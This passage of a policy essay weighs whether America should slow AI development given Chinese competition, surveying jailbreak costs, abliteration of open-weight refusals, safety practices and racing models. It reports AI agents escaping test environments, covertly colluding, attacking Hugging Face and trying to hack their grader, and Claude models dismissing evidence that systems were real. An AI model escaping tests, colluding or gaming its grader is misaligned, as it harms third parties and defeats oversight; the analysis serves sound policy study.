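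American companies differ a lot too. The research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four American models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Concordia AI also monitored models from 15 developers in several countries in late 2025. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

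### Why safeguards on open weights come off

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, and also runs systems that screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and ban abusers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computers, without those systems. As AISI points out, only the refusal training remains, and anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

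One way to remove a model's refusals is to train it a little further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Another, called abliteration, requires no such examples. The user compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. The model keeps most of its abilities but stops refusing. Such models are common enough that *Guardrails Under Test*, a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, included two among the 27 it tested.

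All this works just as well on American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Meta's Llama. A careful developer can make the job harder or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but it can't watch how people use their copies of the model. By contrast, if someone finds a jailbreak for Gemini, Google can fix it for every user.

Openness doesn't account for all of the weakness in Chinese models. CAISI's American comparison models in 2025 included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, and the tests on DeepSeek used prompts rather than edited weights. Concordia AI found that open and closed models were about equally safe overall, though open ones were worse on biology. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst when acting as agents. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent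 has many more chances to do harm than a model that only answers questions.

### Safety work in China

Several Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association, the AI Industry Alliance, in December 2024. The China AI Safety and Development Association repeated them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek didn't join the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven elsewhere. The AI Industry Alliance later wrote separate commitments on AI agent safety, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI.

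Much of the Chinese work on catastrophic risk happens outside the companies that build the best models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory released results from its own tests for them. *A Safety Report*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues in a group led by Fudan University, tested American models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This work means China has people who know how to run the tests, but it doesn't oblige Moonshot or DeepSeek to run them.

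The companies themselves seem less interested in safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It reports that Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as a matter of following government rules, which they already considered a burden, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

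The best evidence of voluntary caution is Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, the company said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model's hacking abilities, in controlled settings. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM models had by then found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

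Z.ai had trained the model to find such flaws, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability grew "faster than we expected". The company deserves some credit for noticing and slowing down. But two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and Z.ai admitted that it couldn't control the model after release. The weights are now public and were downloaded about 410,000 times in a single month. OpenAI and Anthropic chose lasting restrictions instead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that organisations must register to use the two companies' models that are best at hacking.

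Concordia AI's October newsletters covered other signs of change: a new safety department at ByteDance, new curbs on using Kimi for hacking, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task it hasn't done. These steps are too recent to show whether the companies will hold back a profitable model.

### The American record in 2026

American developers had safety failures this year too. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had been covertly communicating and working together before the attack.

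Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real.

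Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). So four of the five American companies in the safety index, including the three with the best grades, had models that entered other organisations' systems without permission.

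The companies have also weakened their safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI, Google and Meta have retreated in similar ways, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A pledge that depends on competitors is weakest in a close race, which is when people who worry about China want American companies to be most careful.

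### Does fuller reporting make American companies look worse?

Differences in disclosure probably distort the comparison of incidents. Much of what outsiders know about incidents such as break-ins comes from the companies themselves, and China has no equivalent of California's reporting rules. The clearest Chinese case, Kimi K3's escape in August, happened in a British test environment rather than at Moonshot. Chinese companies do disclose some incidents. Alibaba reported that an agent had acted without permission, and the institute's reviewers thought the company handled it properly.

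American developers also test more and have models that are better at hacking. A company that never runs hacking tests can't have one go wrong, and a weaker model may fail to break out of the same badly built environment. A fair comparison would require knowing how many tests each company ran and how capable the models were. Nobody has published those figures for Chinese developers.

But disclosure improves a company's grades from the institute. Anthropic got its best grade, a B+, for sharing information, and thorough documents also help a company in other areas. A list of incidents may therefore make American companies look more careless than they are, while the index may make them look more careful than they are.

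Reporting the incidents doesn't excuse them. Connecting a hacking test to the internet by mistake is a basic failure, and similar failures at several companies suggest that testing practices hadn't kept up with what the models could do. The American advantage is mainly that others can learn from these failures.

### Where the difference comes from

A developer that is behind has less reason to test its models thoroughly, because they can't yet do much harm. Z.ai slowed down when GLM-5.3 became unusually good at hacking, which suggests that developers become somewhat more careful as their models become more capable. But a company can get close to the frontier without becoming careful, as xAI did. Soon after GLM-5.3 came out, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and one point above GLM-5.3, yet xAI had received an F for its safety practices.

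Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that developers short of chips are more likely to cut corners on safety, and that America would supply more chips if it really cared about the problem. They have an obvious interest in making that argument. A chip shortage may partly explain gaps in large research projects and in filters that check every request, but it doesn't explain the lack of basic tests. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten runs would cost less than $500. Developers also don't need chips to publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy.

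Open release probably explains most of the difference in practical protection against misuse, since people who have the weights can remove even perfectly trained refusals. But Chinese developers choose to publish the weights, mostly for commercial reasons, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 knowing that it would lose control of a model it had just called dangerous. That counts as a lower standard of caution, even though openness also lets outsiders study the models and use them for defense. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the OpenAI break-in after American models refused to help.

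Priorities and weak legal requirements explain the missing frameworks and the scarcity of published tests better than chips or openness do. DeepSeek has been a leading Chinese developer since early 2025 but still hasn't published a framework. The institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. American law also explains part of the difference, since companies such as xAI might publish less if California didn't require it.

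### Would it last if a Chinese developer led?

Some of the difference would probably shrink if a Chinese company had the world's best model. The company would have a strong commercial reason to keep the model closed, as Alibaba already does with some of its models. It could then screen requests and ban abusers, and its protection against misuse could improve within months.

Closing the weights would do much less about loss of control, which can begin inside the company before any customer sees the model. Preventing it takes staff who look for dangerous behaviour and managers willing to delay a model because of what they find. Z.ai has shown a little of this, but there is hardly any public evidence of it at DeepSeek. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in the same month that British and American testers found the model's safeguards did not prevent hacking.

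The same habits would also be more dangerous if Chinese developers took the lead. They now reach most of the dangerous abilities some months after American developers, so the world has had warning. AISI describes the gap in hacking as time for defenders to prepare. A leading developer can't rely on other developers' models for warning and has to discover new dangers through its own tests, an area in which the three Chinese companies in the index got an F.

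The third premise of the concession argument therefore has reasonable support if Moonshot or DeepSeek would overtake Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but much less if the comparison is between Z.ai and xAI. This support also depends on how the companies behave now. Losing the lead could make American developers less careful too, since several have already made their promises depend on what competitors do.

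## Does it matter for catastrophic risk which country leads?

Fear of China leading in AI involves two possible harms. The leading country might carelessly lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use the AI to take power permanently, which researchers call lock-in.

Loss of control and lock-in have different causes, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. A democracy can lose control of a badly trained AI as easily as a dictatorship can. That risk depends on how hard control is, how careful the developers are and how much time they have. Lock-in depends on who gives the AI its orders and what limits their power. The scarcity of published safety tests from leading Chinese developers is therefore evidence about loss of control, while China's one-party government matters mainly for lock-in.

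Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, call a catastrophe existential if it permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Both extinction and a world dictatorship that never ended would do that, even if everyone alive survived the dictatorship. A brutal regime that fell after 50 years would be a disaster, but longtermists would not call it existential because it was not permanent.

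Another question is whether lock-in is as bad as extinction. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered the chance that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), he said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than run that risk. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning that this attitude could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

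### The case for keeping the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for American leadership in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country with superintelligence could use billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this advantage to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

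Aschenbrenner doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the country that fell behind. He argues that better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one big enough for complete world domination.

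Aschenbrenner's argument about lock-in starts from the fact that dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and generals can stage a coup. He expects robotic police and soldiers, programmed to obey one leader, to remove that check, while AI assesses every citizen for signs of dissent. He admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with such power, but considers its record too bad to take the chance.

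Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead protects against loss of control, because the leader can "cash in" part of it to make sure its systems are safe. For example, it might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI improves itself very fast. A two-year lead would leave room for that delay, but a two-month lead would leave no margin at all. He is therefore open to slowing down, and wants the United States to have a large enough lead to do it.

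Amodei makes a shorter version of the argument in a passage that Bauschard quotes. He expects developers tied to the Communist Party to run alignment risks, in which an AI's goals differ from what its makers intended. Even if they avoided those, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He told ChinaTalk that opposing a race was compatible with supporting export controls, because his worry was that the two countries would be equally matched. Anthropic's paper on 2028 likewise argues that democracies must lead.

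### How much would a lead of months be worth?

The military argument that it matters which country leads depends on a longer lead than America has. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary military progress. In the Gulf War, America's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. To match that gap, America would need an AI lead of two to three years.

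Aschenbrenner allows that a few months could be enough if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. Superhuman hacking, for instance, might disable a rival's forces before anyone had built a new weapon. Nobody can rule that out, but it is a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet. James Fearon, a political scientist cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

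The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It gave the United States a huge advantage but didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, with the help of secrets its spies stole from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to get far enough ahead in AI, for long enough, to impose its values on the world.

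Bauschard adds that a general ranking matters less than a specific gap, such as one side being able to launch cyberattacks that the other can't detect or recover from. That is a fair objection to vague talk of "the lead", though hacking is one of the areas where American models were furthest ahead in 2026.

Bauschard's other objection is less convincing. He accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it will obey Beijing. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers both possibilities. He names loss of control as a danger of Chinese leadership, and domination as the danger that remains if AI stays under control.

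Lock-in inside China may not depend on which country leads. The Chinese government could use models months behind the frontier to watch its citizens and replace its police, and keeping America ahead would do little to prevent that. But which country leads could affect whether the same government gained lasting power over the rest of the world.

American leadership carries a risk of lock-in too. If superintelligence gives a state overwhelming power over other states, whoever controls it inside that state has the same power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman point out that this could be a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, and that a coup would become much easier. Supporters of American leadership reply that America's courts, elections and free press make such a coup less likely than in a country where one party already holds power. That is reasonable,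 but lock-in would still be possible, and those institutions have less chance to work if the project is secret and rushed.

### When is racing in a country's own interest?

The concession argument treats AI as an arms race, in which falling behind is always worse. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) tests that assumption with a series of simple two-player games.

In Grace's arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons and takes ten from the other by building alone, so each does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then adds a chance that building AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units, whoever built it. With a 50% chance of disaster, building alone is worth −1, so neither player wants to go first. But if the rival is already building, joining in is worth −6 and staying out is worth −10.

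The same rules give the payoffs for other chances of disaster. If neither player builds, both get zero.

| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Never build |

With these payoffs, the game stops being an arms race when the chance of disaster passes 45%. The threshold is this high because the payoff for extinction is no worse than the payoff for losing to the rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 8%. Grace reports that the typical machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, so the world may be close to this lower threshold.

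Between 45% and 90%, though, a country whose rival is building still does best by building too. Grace's game is therefore a good argument for both countries holding back together, but a weaker one for a slowdown that China doesn't match. She makes a separate argument for slowing down alone.

In Grace's more detailed model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and safety work also helps the other side. She gives an example in which most people would expect racing to be right, but under her model the careful side should put everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of winning from 50% to zero. The example assumes that AI nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. It also assumes that the rival puts everything into speed and is 5% likely to spoil even a good outcome.

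The rival can use half of the careful side's safety work. If both sides race, about 14% of outcomes go wrong whoever wins, and the rival's victories have an extra 5% chance of going badly, so the chance of the best outcome is roughly 84%. If the careful side does only safety work, the rival is sure to win, but the 14% risk is halved, and the chance of the best outcome rises to about 88%.

Grace attributes to her friends the objection that the rival may not use the safety work. On the figures above, racing is better than working only on safety if the rival benefits from less than about a sixth of the safety work. Chinese developers can read any safety research that Western developers publish, but it is much less certain that they would apply it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* partly answers the objection by arguing that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence,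 so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Grace's friends also reply that a Chinese victory would be worse even if nobody lost control of the AI, because the winners might lock in poorly considered values. She answers that any humans aided by such intelligence would have a similar chance of building a good future. That may be too optimistic about a government that already suppresses criticism of its values. Her stronger point is that a leader's good intentions won't help if the leader hasn't solved the control problem.

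*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares countries racing to build AI to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Seeing other cities do it is no evidence that the horses are safe. But a rival that wrongly believes racing is in its interest will still race, and that matters for a one-sided slowdown.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's case: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They conclude that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

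A rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories. The leader could avoid this if the rival didn't understand the stakes, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. The leader could hide the project, but the buildings, electricity and staff involved would make that very hard. The rival might also hold off if it believed it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because the lead won't last if the rival can steal the leader's work, and the rival has more reason to attack if it can't.

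Loss of control also becomes more likely under these assumptions. A country can only get decisively ahead if AI improves extremely fast, since otherwise its rivals would catch up or intervene. But control is also hardest when AI improves that fast, because methods that work on one system may fail on a much more capable one a few months later.

Katzke and Futerman compare the situation to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above about 11%, so a side can do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably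 race.

Whether a state should race depends heavily on how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with extinction. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state would race. America estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Americans consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, building is the lesser risk. But suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Then the risk of extinction would be only 2% if America held back, against at least 10% if it built superintelligence. Someone who thought extinction far worse than defeat, as Compton did, would therefore hold back, while someone who believed "Better dead than Red" would still build.

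Aschenbrenner replies that a treaty would not hold. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so a country that cheated could gain little by building more. A treaty on superintelligence would be more like an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage with a few months' head start. He would rather the United States build a clear lead first and then offer China a deal, with guarantees of non-interference and a share of the benefits.

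Katzke and Futerman think cheating would be hard because superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. That is probably right while training needs so many chips, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concedes that better algorithms might eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Aschenbrenner's plan also has a weakness, because it requires China to wait while America builds a lead that China can't survive.

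The trust dilemma does not show that America should slow down alone. If China is certain to keep going, racing is America's better choice in the game. *The Manhattan Trap* weakens the case for racing towards a decisive advantage, but it recommends an agreement rather than a unilateral slowdown.

### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state arms to feel safer and its neighbour, feeling less safe, arms in response. This can happen even when both states only want to defend themselves, and it can leave both poorer and in more danger.

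Critics think the American case for leadership may set off this cycle. China could see a lead that Washington considers a safety margin as a reason to act before it is too late. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed AGI was near. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that framing AI mainly as a national security issue helps create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner describes.

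China may, however, race to build AGI whatever Americans say. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to recognize on its own that AGI is important as AI revenue and investment grow. If he is right, American restraint would reassure nobody and only shrink the American lead. The evidence so far is somewhat against him, since Beijing still showed no sign of a state-led rush to AGI more than two years after he wrote, but his prediction could still come true later.

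There are also reasons to doubt that a race would lead to a preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that attacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. It would be strange to risk nuclear war over what looks like harmless software development, but it could quickly stop looking harmless if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba.

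The security dilemma doesn't clearly favour a one-sided slowdown, because giving China the lead would not remove either side's fear. If China moved ahead, the United States, which has the stronger military, would fear that it was running out of time to act before China became too strong. A slowdown that left America modestly ahead would probably frighten both sides less than either a huge American lead or a Chinese one.

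### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper from the University of Oxford, models the trade-off between speed and safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that the AI works as intended equals that team's level of safety, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

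A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth safety × e. The cost of the cut is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

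safety × e/μ = 1/n, which gives safety = μ/(e × n)

If the result is above 1, teams take full precautions. More rivals or more enmity reduces safety, while a larger μ increases it because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
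|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real countries. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to drop its precautions, while a team that doesn't know its position has only an average chance of winning, and so less to gain from taking risks. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding rivals can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

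AI in 2026 is closest to the last column, because companies and governments publish frequent comparisons of each other's models. In that case, the leading team's safety depends only on its lead over the next team and on their enmity:

safety of the leader = lead/e, up to a maximum of 1

With e = 1, a lead of 0.7 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.7, so the chance of disaster is 30%. If the lead shrinks to 0.4, the chance of disaster doubles to 60%. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a tight race is more dangerous than a comfortable one. It also means anything that helps the follower catch up, such as stolen models, makes the leader less careful.

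But the formula also supports using the lead for precautions. At e = 1, the leader uses its whole lead on precautions and still wins, which is close to Amodei's position that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead and no more. At e = 0.5, the leader can take precautions that set it back by twice its lead. The follower could then win by taking fewer precautions, but it doesn't mind the leader's success enough to accept the extra risk of disaster. Reducing hostility can therefore add as much safety as lengthening the lead.

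The leader needs to gain safety in exchange for slowing down. Using the time to make AI controllable is like raising the level of precautions in the model. But a slowdown that only delays the next AI system is like losing capability, because it leaves the leader with a smaller lead and more reason to cut corners later.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out several things that matter for China. It assumes that every team has the same enmity and would be equally careful in the same position, so it can't represent a rival that is careless by habit. It also assumes that the winner takes everything in one step. Finally, it has no spillover between teams, so the real leader can probably delay longer than the model suggests.

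### When does a slowdown reduce the total risk?

Suppose that without a slowdown America keeps the lead and the chance of an existential catastrophe, from loss of control or lock-in, is r_U. Under Chinese leadership it would be r_C. A slowdown cuts the risk under American leadership by Δ, but there is a probability q that it hands the lead to China, in which case the risk is r_C. The total risk with the slowdown is

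(1 − q)(r_U − Δ) + q × r_C

This is lower than r_U only if

(1 − q)Δ > q(r_C − r_U)

The left side is the safety gained if America stays ahead. The right side is the extra danger if it doesn't. Solving for q gives the highest chance of losing the lead that a slowdown can justify:

q < Δ/(Δ + r_C − r_U)

In a purely illustrative example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the United States leads (r_U), and a slowdown lowers that risk by 2 percentage points (Δ) if the United States keeps its lead. If the risk under Chinese leadership (r_C) is 15%, the slowdown reduces total risk only if the chance of losing the lead (q) is below 2/7, or about 29%. If r_C is 30%, q must be below 2/22, or about 9%. A slowdown with a 10% chance of losing the lead would therefore cut total risk from 10% to 8.7% if r_C is 15%, but raise it to 10.2% if r_C is 30%.

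| Risk cut by the slowdown (Δ) | r_C = 12% | r_C = 15% | r_C = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 2 points | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 5 points | 71% | 50% | 20% |

Each percentage is the highest acceptable chance of losing the lead when r_U is 10%. If Chinese leadership is no more dangerous than American leadership, any slowdown that reduces risk is worth having.

Two people can agree on how careful Chinese developers would be and still disagree widely about r_C, the risk under Chinese leadership. Suppose both put the risk under American leadership at 8% for loss of control and 2% for lock-in. Both think Chinese developers would be slightly less careful, which raises loss of control to 10%. If one puts lock-in under Chinese leadership at 5% and the other puts it at 20%, their totals are 15% and 30%. Better safety testing in China would hardly narrow that gap, because they disagree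 only about lock-in.

The limit on q also depends on how much weight people give to lock-in. If the pessimist considered lock-in only half as bad as extinction, the comparison would be between 9% and 20%, and the limit would rise from 9% to about 15%.

Modest safety rules pass the test easily. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they would add 1% to 2% to training costs. If that increase created a 1% chance of losing the lead, the rules would need to cut risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, even with r_C at 30%. A slowdown long enough to use up most of the lead would be much harder to justify.

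The formula assumes America either keeps or loses its lead, so it leaves out the danger of a close race. Suppose America stayed ahead, but the slowdown had a 40% chance of leaving the two countries almost level, and a race that close added five points of risk. That would add two points of expected risk, cancelling the whole two-point gain.

The calculation also assumes that America would certainly keep the lead without a slowdown. If China might take the lead anyway, only the chance that a slowdown adds counts against slowing down. r_C may also fall during a slowdown, because Chinese developers could use safety research that Western developers publish. If r_C fell from 15% to 13%, the limit on q would rise from 29% to 40%. The calculation leaves out war too, and including it could shift the answer in either direction.

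The length of the slowdown affects both Δ and q. The first months are likely to add the least risk, because the lead is still long enough that China has little chance of passing. Later months add more as the lead shrinks. The best time to stop is when another month would add as much risk, through a lost lead or a tighter race, as it would remove through safety work. That point comes sooner if companies don't use the time for safety work.

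## What have the 2026 plans to slow down done about China?

The best-known plan of 2026, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, would slow American developers and protect their lead by keeping advanced chips from China. By early December, Anthropic had taken a few small steps on its own. The American and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.

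### What Amodei wants

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for a slower pace. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

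He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study. If he is right, a month of delay is worth more now than it was then. But it also uses up a larger share of the American lead, which has shrunk since 2023.

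The September plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Some bank supervisors work this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

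*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the second essay, came out on 30 November and turned the plan into five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and let the evaluators in. The law would also pace the frontier and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

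### Why he pairs pacing with chip controls

Amodei wants the extra time without giving up the American lead. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In his September essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. By November he was backing three chip bills, which Mowshowitz lists as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

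As a rough calculation, suppose American companies work at half speed for a year and half of China's progress depends on America's. The companies would delay their own progress by six months and lose three months of their lead. By the DeepSeek researchers' estimate, ending distillation would give America three to six months back. But if it also cut the share of China's progress that depends on America's to a quarter, the slowdown would shorten the lead by four and a half months instead of three. So if the controls worked, they might regain roughly as much of the lead as the slowdown lost.

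But Anthropic wanted tighter controls before it wanted a slower pace. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company was asking for those controls in July.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But his objection to stopping, that an authoritarian state would then build it first, would still apply. Only an agreement with China would remove that objection, and American companies have less influence over that step than over any other in his plan.

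### What the companies have done

Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for capabilities research. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

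These steps give up little of the lead over China, since forecasters think the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The delay could even protect the lead, because one of its main purposes is to make the model's weights harder to steal, and China would catch up at once if it stole them.

OpenAI and the others have promised less. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI,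 and the White House was considering making the terms binding.

The accord concedes nothing to China because it doesn't call for anyone to slow down. It could still be useful later, since companies that agreed to slow down would need audits to show they were doing so. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace frontier AI development, but that is not a limit anyone can check.

In a September interview, Leicht and Singer explained what such a limit would require. Leicht said companies first had to agree on what counts as paced development. It could mean stopping at certain levels of capability, capping the computing power used for research, or changing how much a company spends on new models compared with serving existing ones. The choice matters for China because a capability level gives Chinese developers a fixed target to reach, while a cap on research computing lets American companies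 keep adding chips for other uses.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Trump answered the September essay with a series of Truth Social posts saying that whoever wins AI wins. Later that month he told reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Leicht thinks Trump's stance could stop even willing companies from slowing down, because some people argue that the president could use antitrust law against any agreement between them.

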